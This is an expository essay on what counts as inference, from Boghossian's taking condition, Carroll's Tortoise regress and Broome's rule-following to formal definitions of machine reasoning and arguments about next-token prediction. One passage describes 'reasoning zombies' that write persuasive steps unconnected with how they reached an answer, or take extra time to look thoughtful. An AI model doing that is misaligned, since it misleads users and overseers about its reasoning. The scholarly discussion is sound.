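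McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, find these arguments weak. People often reason without any view about whether their premises guarantee a conclusion or only make it likely. Boghossian says we can't make the inference to Fermat's theorem because we can't take the axioms to support it. But that inability needs explaining too, and whatever explains it may also directly explain why we can't make the inference. The argument from agency is harder to dismiss, because the difference between working something out and having it pop into one's head is familiar. But that difference does not obviously require a thought about support, and attempts to say what such a thought would do run into a puzzle from 1895.

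### The Tortoise's regress

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise asks Achilles to write three statements from a proof of Euclid's in a notebook:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Anyone can see that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but says he does not yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. The conversation then goes like this:

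1. Achilles asks him to accept the missing statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down with the other premises.
2. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z. The Tortoise answers that he could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from them. So Achilles asks him to accept D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
3. The Tortoise accepts D but still not Z. He is waiting for E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

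Months later they are still adding premises, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps. The first added premise, H₁, is (A and B) → Z, where the arrow means "if … then". Each later one has the form Hₙ₊₁ = (A and B and H₁ and … and Hₙ) → Z. However many of these the Tortoise accepts, there is always another that he hasn't accepted.

Achilles goes wrong by treating the step from premises to conclusion as one more premise. Calling the step a rule does not help if the Tortoise merely agrees to the rule, as he agreed to C. Harman points out that the Tortoise could accept "from A and B, infer Z" and still refuse Z. The Tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and no further statement can supply it.

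The taking condition risks repeating Achilles' mistake. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief. If that belief works as an additional premise, it plays the same role as C, and the thinker needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion. If it isn't a premise, we still need to explain how it leads the thinker to the conclusion.

It is also hard to explain how the thinker acquires the belief. McHugh and Way describe a detective who believes that the butler's fingerprints on the weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. The detective would seem to infer this from a more general belief about what fingerprints show. But that inference would require its own belief about support, and so on without end.

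Boghossian saw these problems and first tried to solve them by treating inference as following a rule. But to follow a rule such as answering every email immediately, you have to know the rule, notice that an email has arrived and infer that you must answer it now. If inferring requires following a rule, and following a rule requires inferring, nobody could do either. He nevertheless concluded in 2012 that inference is rule-following, and that rule-following cannot be analysed. Wright (2012), commenting on the paper, thought Boghossian should give up the taking condition instead.

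In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian keeps the taking condition but gives new answers to the regress. He now treats taking as an intuition, a vivid impression that if the premises are true the conclusion must be, which people can have without inferring it from anything. To show that this impression could guide a thinker without a further inference, he draws a comparison with a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and, when it does, just hits one. Smithies replies that the player hits a backhand because he believes that the ball is coming to his left. That belief combines with his conditional intention to produce the stroke, a process that has the form of an inference, however fast it is. Smithies grants that he has not shown Boghossian's idea to be incoherent. Still, the tennis player is not the clear example of guidance without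 inference that Boghossian intended.

### Inference without taking

McHugh and Way replace taking with a weaker condition, treating. To take one thing to support another is to represent it as support. Treating it as support doesn't require this, just as a person who strides across a frozen pond treats the ice as solid even if she has never thought about its strength. Someone who infers treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, which commits her to the claim that they do. If she relies on her horoscope to conclude that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no guide to tests, she is irrational. Boghossian's defenders use such cases to argue that everyone who infers must believe that the premises support the conclusion. McHugh and Way answer that the case shows only that, to be rational, she must not reject the support or leave it in doubt. She may have no view about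 it at all, as is true of most people most of the time.

This explains what an inference commits a thinker to, but not how inference differs from association. McHugh and Way leave that to a fuller theory, which might appeal to the aim of reaching true beliefs or to rule-following. They argue that such a theory would make taking unnecessary, because specifying the right causal connection between the beliefs would already rule out the depressed man's case.

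Smithies argues more directly that taking doesn't exclude the wrong kind of causation. Suppose the depressed man does mistakenly take his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and these thoughts together cause him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. Surely he hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain. But the same thoughts could also cause him, by the same sort of association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then believe the conclusion because he takes the premise to support it, and he still would not have inferred it. Boghossian concedes in a footnote that the taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way". Smithies thinks that if Boghossian can leave the right way unexplained, his critics can too.

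Smithies himself holds that in an inference, one belief is based on another through the right kind of causation, and he doubts that anyone can define that kind in simpler terms. He supports this view with inferences that people make without reflection. Suppose you know that your friend will cancel a bike ride if it rains, and you hear a forecast of rain. You may conclude that the ride is off without thinking about what you know of your friend. You might even go to bed unsure whether the ride is on and wake up with the answer. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, likewise argues that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why.

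An account that leaves the right kind of causation undefined gives no help with disputed cases. Smithies thinks the depressed man already believed that the world was full of suffering, and his moment of fun only brought the belief to mind. If the man had instead formed the belief for the first time, Smithies thinks it would be unclear why we should call this association and not a bizarre inference. That is a fair point about the example, but someone studying an unfamiliar reasoner would need a way to tell the two apart.

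Boghossian considers the proposal that a step is an inference if the premises caused the conclusion and the thinker would cite them if asked for her reasons. He rejects it because what she would say later cannot determine what moved her at the time. Her answer may be very good evidence, but it doesn't make the step an inference. Smithies adds that people often act for one reason while sincerely believing they acted for another.

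### Following a rule

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, agrees with Boghossian that reasoning is following a rule but thinks we can say what following a rule is. You follow a rule when you act on a disposition both to do a certain thing and for doing it to seem right to you relative to the rule. If you pick 125 when someone asks for a random number, it doesn't seem right in the way that it does as the answer to 68 + 57.

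Openness to correction is an essential part of what Broome means by "seeming right", which is not a feeling. Someone who says that nine sixes are 54 is disposed to stop thinking so if she checks, say by taking 6 from 60, and gets a different result. She has this disposition even if she is too confident ever to check. If she had picked the number at random, there would be nothing for her to check.

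This avoids the regress because the most basic steps don't depend on any further reasoning, or on a belief that one ought to take them. It also allows for error. "Reasoning mistakenly is reasoning", Broome writes, and he describes two ways of doing it. A person can follow a good rule incorrectly, as when she makes a slip in multiplication that she would catch on checking. Or she can follow an incorrect rule, in which case her answer may still seem right however often she checks. Someone who regularly affirms the consequent is probably following an incorrect rule. The same may be true of the people who missed the same everyday puzzles again when Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the questions.

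Broome's account deals easily with the depressed man, whose gloomy thought does not seem right relative to any rule. The woman with the theory of happiness could go over her steps again and might change her mind. Wilt is a harder case, because the fault in his brain might also make it seem right to him to go from wilted lettuce to twelve wins, and it might keep seeming right whenever he checks. Broome would then apparently have to say that Wilt is following a rule, though a crazy one. That may be acceptable, since Boghossian himself did not want to assume any limit on how badly a person can reason. But anyone who is sure that a brain fault can't be an inference will want a further condition on where the disposition came from.

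Broome thinks that his account meets the taking condition anyway. He argues that if you are disposed to believe the conclusion when you believe the premises, and this seems right to you, then you have implicitly taken the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way object that he doesn't explain why such a disposition amounts to taking. At most, they say, it might show that the reasoner does not reject the claim that the premises support the conclusion. Broome does not need to win this argument, because he thinks that Boghossian should not have imposed the condition in the first place.

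A more serious objection comes from a problem about rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. The rule for addition covers infinitely many sums, but a person's dispositions are finite, so they seem to fit many rules that differ only for numbers too large for her to add. It is then unclear what makes addition the rule she is following. Broome suggests that her settled dispositions, the ones that would survive repeated checking, determine which rule she follows. But these do not cover very large numbers either, and *Broome on reasoning and rule-following* concludes that his discussion does not answer the problem. The problem affects every account of rule-following, though, and nobody takes it to show that people cannot add.

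### Children, animals and machines

Two children, Luke and Drew, are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree and thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding there, so he must be behind the hedge. Boghossian uses this example and counts it as reasoning. But if Luke has to take his premises to support his conclusion, he seems to need some concept of support. Boghossian later replied that children grasp a simple version of this concept around the age of three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality, and that the taking can be tacit. Similarly, an adult who unlocks a phone while thinking about something else is still using the procedure she once learned step by step.

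Smithies describes a toddler with only a few words who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that hears it and fetches a ball to play with. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know it except by inference. On Smithies' account, inference only requires basing one belief on another in the right way. McHugh and Way likewise want to allow for reasoners who have no concept of a reason.

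Broome's account is more demanding than Smithies' but less demanding than Boghossian's. Broome points out that a child who avoids the cracks in the pavement is following a rule, though she need not think she has any reason to do so. But a reasoner must be open to correction about the inferential step itself. If the toddler runs to the door, finds a neighbour and stops believing that her father is home, she has corrected her conclusion. Broome's account also requires that the step from the noise to her father would stop seeming right to her if she had some way of checking it. Experiments would have to establish whether this is true of very young children and animals.

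Boghossian excludes animals altogether. He says he is interested in the kind of inference for which we can hold a thinker responsible, and he doubts that animals could have reasoned differently. Smithies answers that we don't blame toddlers or dogs for their actions either, yet they plainly act for reasons. Part of this dispute is about which kind of reasoning to study. The taking condition may well be true of careful, reflective reasoning, and McHugh and Way say they are not attacking that narrower claim. But it is too strong as a condition on all reasoning, because it requires anything that reasons to have a thought about reasoning.

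Boghossian excludes machines for the same reason he excludes animals, which is that we don't hold them responsible for their inferences. With machines, he says, we at best hold their designers, builders or users responsible. But this is a fact about whom we blame, and if it doesn't disqualify the toddler, it shouldn't by itself disqualify a machine. Millière and Buckner identify a different obstacle. Demanding accounts like Boghossian's treat reasoning as a change in a thinker's beliefs or intentions, and it is controversial whether language models have either. If they have neither, they cannot reason on such accounts, however good their answers are.

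Other accounts, which Millière and Buckner call naturalistic, define inference by the kind of computation involved. Nicholas Shea distinguishes processes that depend on particular contents from processes that work the same way whatever the content. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" uses a process of the first kind. "If p then q; p; therefore q" is of the second kind, because it works the same way whatever p and q stand for. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add that the process must operate on sentence-like representations and follow a logical rule, which fits deduction but would exclude a doctor's diagnosis. Buckner has proposed a minimum standard, with animals in mind, that allows reasoning with mental maps and judgements of similarity, guided by rules of thumb. To meet it, a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure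 of a problem, not just memorised responses. Lawrence and Maasch, whose definition draws on Broome, set a stricter standard than Buckner's because they require the machine to apply its rules exactly.

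## Two formal definitions, exact rule-following and adaptive search

An experimenter cannot look for "the right kind of causation" until someone defines it. Two recent papers by AI researchers try to do this formally. Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning as the exact application of rules. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search in which a system chooses each step, and decides when to stop, based on what it has found so far. Both definitions concern the process rather than the answer, but only the second clearly excludes Block's table of stored replies.

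### Rules, beliefs and evidence

Lawrence and Maasch describe a system at step t by its state, Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩, which has three parts:

- Bₜ is the system's beliefs, meaning information it has generated itself, such as the conclusions of earlier steps.
- Eₜ is its evidence, meaning information that has reached it from outside.
- Rₜ is its set of rules, each of which is a function that turns a given input into one definite output.

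"Belief" here means any information the system has produced and stored, so the definition does not depend on whether machines believe things as people do.

Some rules, called local rules, change the beliefs. Others, called meta rules, change the rules themselves, which is how a system can learn. At each step the system takes in any new evidence and then applies one rule of each kind:

Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

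Rₜ₊₁ = m(Rₜ, Bₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁)

Here r is the local rule and m is the meta rule, and both must come from the current set Rₜ. A system that never revises its rules uses a meta rule that returns them unchanged. The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. Check the stopping rule. If the state satisfies it, return the beliefs and the trace.
2. Take in any new evidence.
3. Select a local rule and apply it to get new beliefs.
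4. Select a meta rule and apply it to get the new set of rules.
5. Record the change in the trace and go back to 1.

Lawrence and Maasch treat reasoning as only the repeated application of rules. They assign selecting, stopping and writing the trace to the "reasoner", the goal-directed system that carries out the process. They intend the scheme to be broad enough to cover, for example, a Bayesian statistician, whose belief is a probability, whose evidence is the latest observation, and whose rule is Bayes' theorem. It also covers a program that learns by trial and error using the rule new = old + α(target − old). If the program expected a reward of 10 and received 14, and α is 0.5, its new estimate is 12.

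### A syllogism in two steps

Suppose a system has to find out whether all spaniels are warm-blooded, given three premises: all spaniels are dogs (P1), all dogs are mammals (P2), and all mammals are warm-blooded (P3). It has one local rule, the chaining rule, which lets it add "all X are Z" to its beliefs when they include "all X are Y" and "all Y are Z". It stops when its beliefs include "all spaniels are warm-blooded".

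| Step | Rule applied | Beliefs afterwards | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No |
| 1 | Chaining, to P1 and P2 | All spaniels are mammals | No |
| 2 | Chaining, to the new belief and P3 | All spaniels are mammals; all spaniels are warm-blooded | Yes |

In symbols, B₀ = ∅, B₁ = {all spaniels are mammals} and B₂ = B₁ ∪ {all spaniels are warm-blooded}. The evidence and the rules stay the same, as they do in any ordinary deduction.

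The system could have started with P2 and P3 instead, which give "all dogs are warm-blooded". Since a rule must have one definite output, chaining P1 with P2 and chaining P2 with P3 are strictly speaking two different rules, and the selector picks between them. A bad selector might choose to chain P1 with P2 forever. The system would never answer the question, but by this definition it would still be reasoning, because each step would apply a rule exactly. Lawrence and Maasch accept this, and say that a selector could choose at random, or work against the system's goal, without making the process less valid.

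### Strict about execution, lenient about the rule

Lawrence and Maasch say a step has process validity if and only if it arises from applying a rule in Rₜ to the contents of the state. They add that a system must always execute each rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes".

Lawrence and Maasch's "not sometimes" requirement is that when a system uses a rule, the result is exactly what the rule prescribes. It can't mean that the system must apply a rule whenever the rule fits. Their selector is free to leave the chaining rule unused, so they can agree with Harman (1984) that it is sometimes better to give up a premise.

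That still leaves two readings. On the weaker one, a run counts as reasoning if every step in it was exact. On the stronger one, the system must have a mechanism that makes every run exact. The reasoner with 99% accuracy per step completes about 37% of its 100-step chains without error. On the weaker reading, it reasons in those chains but not in the rest, although it worked the same way in all of them. On the stronger reading, it never reasons. Lawrence and Maasch seem to intend the stronger reading, because they use the word "always" and demand guarantees in fields such as medicine and policing.

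The definition is much less strict about which rules a system has. Suppose a program's rule is to add "all X are Z" whenever it has "all X are Y" and "all Z are Y". Given that all cats are mammals and all dogs are mammals, it concludes that all cats are dogs. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is logically invalid. But the program has executed its rule perfectly, so its step has process validity. Lawrence and Maasch state explicitly that any rule of the right type gives a valid output, whether or not that output is true.

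They call a valid step sound if all its premises are true by some outside standard, and they count the rules as one source of premises. The cat program's fallacious rule would presumably make its step unsound. So a system can reason and do it badly, which any reasonable definition should allow. Under their definition, two people with conflicting moral principles can also both reason validly to opposite verdicts, as long as each applies her own principles exactly.

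However, Broome counted both following a bad rule correctly and making a mistake in following a good rule as reasoning, while Lawrence and Maasch's definition includes only the first. By their standard, a student who affirms the consequent every time is reasoning, but a mathematician who knows the right rule and drops a minus sign is not, at least on that occasion. Most people would sooner say that the student was not reasoning than that the mathematician was not.

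### People rarely execute rules exactly

If exactness is required, the standard excludes people for much the same reason that a ban on logical errors does. A reasoner may follow bad rules but may not make mistakes in applying them, and people often make such mistakes. Lawrence and Maasch say they make no claims about reasoning in natural intelligences, so a defender could answer that the definition was meant only for machines.

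They could give that answer, but it would limit what we can conclude from the definition. If "reasoning" means one thing for people and another for machines, finding that a model does not reason doesn't imply that it lacks something people have. The answer also fits badly with the rest of their argument. They see no justification for reinventing reasoning to suit generative AI, and they build on Broome and on the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who both wrote about people. Simon's theory of bounded rationality, which they quote with approval, starts from the limits on people's ability to reason.

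A defender could also say that people who slip are exactly following some other rule. This is sometimes true. A child who works out 52 − 38 as 26 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top, and if so she will make the same mistake in similar sums. But for a one-off slip, the rule would have to be something like "subtract correctly, except in this sum". Anyone can invent a rule like that for any behaviour, so if such rules are allowed, no behaviour will count as inexact.

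Exactness is more convincing as a safeguard. Lawrence and Maasch argue that a benchmark covers only finitely many cases, so a good score is weak protection against rare events and deliberate attacks. They point to Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows by rule. Their argument is a good reason to want machine-checked proofs where a lot depends on the result, but it does not show that someone who wrote a flawed first draft of a proof wasn't reasoning.

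### Every program executes some rule exactly

The definition has the opposite problem with computers, which satisfy it too easily. Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge this in an appendix. Any fixed program fits their scheme, including one that replies "4" to every question, which they say "vacuously meets the standard". Block's table fits too, because it exactly executes the rule "find the matching string and give the stored reply". Yet Lawrence and Maasch wanted to distinguish reasoning from memorisation, among other things.

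They respond that fitting the definition means little by itself, and that useful reasoning will usually also have to meet demands such as soundness, the user's preferences and limits on resources. The program that always outputs "4" is no use to someone who wants sums done. But a complete table of correct sums would satisfy that person, and the only objection to it would be its size. Once the extra demands are mostly about the answers, the definition loses much of its advantage over a benchmark score.

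Another example in the appendix is a simple program that predicts the next word from the last one. It uses counts from a body of text:

P(next word | last word) = count(last word, next word) / count(last word)

If "peanut" appears 100 times and "butter" follows it 60 times, the probability of "butter" after "peanut" is 0.6. The program writes the word with the highest probability, then repeats the calculation. Lawrence and Maasch accept this as valid probabilistic reasoning, even when the resulting text is false, because the rules are about frequency, not truth. They describe large language models as a more complex version of this program. If so, a language model always reasons, at least about which token comes next, and it is hard to see how it could ever merely appear to reason.

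Judging whether a machine follows rules exactly requires first fixing a level of description. For example, many programs add 0.1 and 0.2 and return 0.30000000000000004, which is slightly wrong as addition but exactly right as the output of the standard procedure for adding binary approximations. Similarly, a mathematician's neurons obey the laws of physics perfectly even when she drops a minus sign. For the question about spaniels, the relevant states contain statements about classes, and the relevant rules lead from some of these statements to others. A chatbot that writes "all spaniels are warm-blooded" only because similar sentences were common in its training data has not applied the chaining rule, even if its underlying arithmetic is exact.

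Lawrence and Maasch come close to this in their guidelines for researchers. They ask anyone who claims that a system reasons to specify its beliefs, evidence and rules for the problem at hand, and to say whether each new belief provably comes from a rule. They also want the process to be "beyond standard ML inference", meaning more than the ordinary running of a trained model. The guidelines don't include a test of whether a researcher has chosen the right level. Even with the level settled, checking a neural network is difficult. Their 2026 poster, which has the same title as their paper, lists as open questions whether a network's parameters can store rules and what mechanism would ensure that the network applied them exactly. They mention one partial solution, having the network write a program and leaving the exact execution to a compiler.

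### Reasoning zombies

Specifying the level also clarifies the term "reasoning zombie". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. A reasoning zombie appears to reason but lacks the mechanisms needed for process validity. A language model could therefore follow rules exactly at the level of tokens and still be a reasoning zombie at the level of syllogisms.

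Lawrence and Maasch believe that imperfect zombies already exist, but they do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models are among them. They say a zombie might pass for a reasoner by writing persuasive steps unconnected with how it reached its answer, or by taking extra time to look thoughtful. They compare some traces to a stream of consciousness, in which one thought follows another without logical progression. They think anyone who says that a trace is more than this has to prove it.

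*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, by contrast, argues that some reasoning consists purely in imitating the principles of reasoning, as when people use a method they have learned without grasping why it works. Lawrence and Maasch would also have to count a pupil who does long division by rote as reasoning if she never goes wrong, because she is executing a rule exactly. The two positions disagree about a pupil who usually gets it right. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* concedes that reasoning without understanding is brittle and prone to mistakes of common sense, but treats this as a weakness in the reasoning, whereas Lawrence and Maasch hold that a system that executes its rules unreliably isn't reasoning at all.

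Their published replies to critics deal with other complaints. They answer the claim that rule-based AI failed decades ago by saying that a system can learn its rules from data, without people writing them in. They answer the claim that only performance matters by saying that it depends on the job, since a zombie works perfectly well for some purposes. By July 2026, Lawrence and Maasch were presenting the paper under a new title that calls reasoning a "learnable rule-based process". Their slides, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), contrast reasoning with "superficial emulation" and keep the requirement of exact execution.

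### Reasoning as search

Nwadike and colleagues start from a remark by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Sometimes the mind sees at once how two ideas are related, as when it sees that white is not black. When it can't, it has to find other ideas that connect them, and Locke called this searching "reasoning". Nwadike and colleagues turn the thought into a formula. A system starts with an input x and passes through a series of intermediate states:

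s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Each f is a step that changes one state into the next, and the system chooses each step based on the state it has reached. A test H checks whether the system has reached its goal, and the system stops at the first k for which H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the choice of the next step and the stopping point must depend on the intermediate states, so having several steps is not enough.

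The spaniel example shows this if we add two premises that are true enough but unhelpful: all dogs are loyal, and all spaniels have long ears. A searcher starts from "spaniels" and tries "long ears", which leads nowhere. She goes back and tries "dogs", then "loyal", which also leads nowhere. She then tries "mammals", reaches "warm-blooded" and stops. With different premises she would have taken a different, perhaps longer, route. In Lawrence and Maasch's scheme, the selector and the stopping rule do this choosing and stopping, and both are outside reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues instead treat choosing and stopping as the defining feature of reasoning.

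### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two simpler ways of getting a right answer. One is memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of text the system has seen before, which tends to fail if the wording changes much. Their example is a question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could work out the answer, "appeal to ignorance", without having met the term.

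They use "comprehension" to mean answering by learned association, in a way that still works when the question is reworded. An example is the question of where Sammy might go if he wanted to go where the people were. The options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right one.

The example for reasoning is a multiple-choice question about a special education programme for children aged three to five. A study finds that the programme improves the children's chances at school, and the report concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The solver has to choose the option that best exposes the flaw in this argument. The correct option is that, unknown to the investigators, many of the children had already received some other education. To find it, the solver has to consider how each option would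 affect the argument.

Whether a question calls for reasoning, comprehension or memorisation can depend on the solver. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth. One that has seen 10,000 may answer the next almost automatically, which would be comprehension. And if the test question itself was in the training data, the model may have memorised the answer.

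This makes it risky to sort questions by reading them, which Nwadike and colleagues sometimes do. One of their examples of comprehension is a patient's argument that pharmacists' objections to doctors selling medicine don't count because pharmacists have a financial interest. The solver must choose the best of four descriptions of how the argument works. Some readers would see the answer at once, but others would test each description against the argument, which looks like the search that the education question is supposed to require.

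More surprisingly, Nwadike and colleagues class "grokking" as a special case of comprehension. In grokking, a network that has seemed only to memorise its training examples begins, after much further training, to get new examples right. So a network might learn a general method that works on examples it has never seen and still not reason in their sense, because the method involves no search.

### Why one pass has a fixed depth

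A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is a stack of layers, and the input goes through each layer once. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, so the network cannot add steps within a single pass when a question needs more.

Nwadike and colleagues rely here on results by the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who, they report, proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can do no more in one pass than TC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits. Researchers do not expect such circuits to handle problems in which the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input.

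Following a trail is a problem of this kind. Imagine 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. You start at box 1, go to the box it names, and continue for 256 moves. Done one at a time, this takes 256 look-ups. A machine that can work on all the boxes at once can do it faster. It finds where two moves lead from every box, then four, then eight, and reaches 256 in eight rounds, since 2⁸ = 256. For 512 moves it needs nine. The number of rounds grows slowly as the trail gets longer, while the number of layers in a network stays fixed. Because the growth is slow, the limit matters little for short problems like the spaniel syllogism, whose two steps are well within what a network with dozens of layers can do.

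Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because the model can take as many passes as the problem needs. Nwadike and colleagues report that Merrill and Sabharwal showed, in an idealised setting, that a transformer that writes t(n) steps for an input of length n can simulate any computation that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) completes in t(n) steps. A trace fixed at three or five steps would not be enough, because the amount of work could not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

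Some newer designs carry an internal memory from token to token. Nwadike and colleagues cite a further proof, by Merrill and others, that common versions of these designs still can't get round the limit without writing. They explain this as a trade-off in which networks train quickly on modern chips by handling many parts of the calculation at once, which leaves little room for steps that must be done in order.

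These results show what a transformer could do with suitable settings. They do not show that training produces such settings, or that the steps in a particular trace contributed to the answer, which is a question about faithfulness. They also do not make writing part of the definition. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be silent, and point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking kept reasoning after he lost the ability to speak.

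### What the search definition leaves out and lets in

Most people would call it a small piece of reasoning to hear a forecast of rain and conclude that your friend's bike ride is off. Nwadike and colleagues' verbal definition requires a chain of intermediate concepts, which this inference lacks. It is less clear whether their formula excludes it, because the formula allows k to be 1. One could say that you ran a search that succeeded at the first step and would have continued otherwise. Whether the inference counts as reasoning would then depend on what you would have done with a harder question.

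The definition more clearly excludes any fixed routine. To convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, you subtract 32, multiply by 5 and divide by 9, so 212 becomes 180, then 900, then 100. The steps and the stopping point are the same every time. The conversion follows rules exactly, and Lawrence and Maasch would count it as reasoning, but it involves no search. It may be right to call it mere calculation, but the definition would also exclude a proof that a student has practised until the order of the steps is automatic, even if she understands and could defend each line.

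The search definition accommodates human error better than the rule-following definition does. It doesn't require each step to be correct, so a searcher who misreads a premise is still searching. Nwadike and colleagues assess the correctness of traces separately. But if the test H is true only when the searcher has reached the goal, someone who stops at a wrong conclusion never satisfies it, and neither does a mathematician who works on a problem for a year and gives up. To count both as reasoning, the definition has to let H be the searcher's own test, which may be mistaken, and has to include unfinished searches.

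The definition admits searches that few people would call reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues themselves list looking up a file on a computer as an instance of the formula. The formula also covers finding a name in an alphabetical directory by opening it in the middle, choosing the half that must contain the name, and repeating. With 1,000 names this takes at most ten looks, and both the next look and the stopping point depend on what the last one showed. The definition in words requires the search to run through concepts, which might exclude the directory, but nothing in the formula corresponds to "concepts".

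The formula also doesn't require any state to support the next one. Lawrence and Maasch quote Simon, who observed that people can regard the same theorem-proving program as searching or as reasoning: "Search is centrally concerned with discovery, reasoning with proof." People call it search when they are interested in how the program finds a path to the theorem, and reasoning when they are interested in whether each new statement follows from the earlier ones. Lawrence and Maasch conclude that search often helps a reasoner but is neither necessary for reasoning nor the same as it.

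### The same question under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to five ways of tackling the question about spaniels. The relevant rules here are those for deriving one statement about classes from another.

| What the solver does | Lawrence and Maasch | Nwadike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always chains P1 with P2, chains the result with P3, and stops | Reasoning | Not reasoning |
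| Tries various premises, backs out of dead ends, and stops on reaching an answer | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Searches in the same way, but misapplies the chaining rule once | Not reasoning | Reasoning |
| Searches in the same way, but also has a fallacious rule and applies it exactly | Reasoning, but unsound | Reasoning |
| Remembers that spaniels are warm-blooded | Not reasoning | Not reasoning |

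The solver that slips and the solver with the fallacious rule might write the same false sentence. Lawrence and Maasch's verdict then depends on whether the sentence came from a rule the solver has. An experimenter could check by giving each solver several similar problems, since a rule should produce the same mistake again and a slip usually won't. The solver with the fixed routine and the one that searches may also give identical answers to the original question. To tell them apart, the experimenter could add a link to the chain, such as "all warm-blooded animals need food", and ask whether all spaniels need food. The fixed routine would stop one step too early.

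When a language model writes out the spaniel argument, Lawrence and Maasch's definition fits a single pass through the network better than it fits the written steps. In a single pass, the network carries out a fixed calculation, which follows rules about tokens exactly but leaves no room for an open-ended search. Nwadike and colleagues' definition fits the written steps better, because there the model can try a premise, drop it and continue for as long as it needs to, so it may well be searching. However, nothing guarantees that each written sentence follows from earlier ones by the exact application of a rule.

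## Whether next-word prediction rules out reasoning

A language model writes out the spaniel argument one token at a time, just as it would write a limerick. Many people conclude from this that the model isn't reasoning, because they think a system that only predicts the next word can at best appear to reason.

People who raise this objection can accept that models are often right. They argue that training adjusted the model to continue human text, which is full of arguments, so a good continuation would look like an argument whether or not the model reasoned. The look of the text is therefore no evidence of reasoning. They add that we already know how the model produces each word, so we can explain what it writes without supposing that it reasons. A reasoning trace is no better evidence, because the model produces it in the same way.

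### An appearance of abduction

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply the objection to abduction, the proposing of explanations. If you ask a chatbot why a car might not start on a cold morning, it may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then pick the battery as the likelier cause. In their view, a mechanic who gave the same answer would have weighed hypotheses, whereas the model strings together sentences that are probable in text about car trouble. Even its final choice of the battery follows a conversational pattern learned from people, who usually end that way. They conclude that models have a "stochastic" core (one governed by probabilities) and only appear to perform abduction.

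Floridi and colleagues start from the technical premise that a model learns a probability distribution over tokens and generates text from it, without checking the text against the world. A person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model given the word "smoke" predicts the word "fire". They grant that a model asked for a possible cause of smoke will offer fire, but they say it has learned this relation only as an association between words.

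The argument cannot rest on randomness. A model set to always take the most probable token gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, and nobody thinks this setting makes it a reasoner. A mathematician is also still reasoning when she tosses a coin to decide which approach to try first. Floridi and colleagues themselves note that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level of description. If Jones wears a suit only when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to his coworkers but not to anyone who saw the coin.

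The argument depends on the claim that the model has learned only verbal associations and checks nothing. That claim may be true, but it does not follow from the fact that the model predicts tokens. Floridi and colleagues support it mainly with failures, such as invented sources and puzzles that a model can no longer solve once someone rewords them. They suggest that where models outperform people, the models had seen many similar problems. This explanation is harder to apply to OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem. The mathematician Steven Strogatz says the solution joins two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried. The training data may well have contained the ideas it combines, but presumably not the finished argument.

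### The model as a Markov chain

Højer gives the objection a mathematical form. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, L, and its next-token probabilities depend on nothing else. He therefore treats it as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state, which here is the last L tokens. A function κ, called a kernel, describes the whole process:

κ(y | x) = the probability that the model continues the text x with y

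On this view, logic can appear in a model only as a regularity in κ, and Højer defines two such regularities. First, if y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model respects that rule to within δ when κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ. Second, rewording x without changing its logic should shift the probabilities by at most a small amount, ε.

Suppose a model answers "yes", the right answer, to the spaniel question with probability 0.98, but with probability 0.90 when we reorder the premises. Then δ is 0.10, because the lower probability is 0.10 short of 1, and ε is 0.08, the change between the two versions. A perfect logical mechanism would score zero on both. Training rewards the model for matching its data, not for making δ and ε small, so Højer concludes that any logic in the output is a by-product of the data and is not guaranteed.

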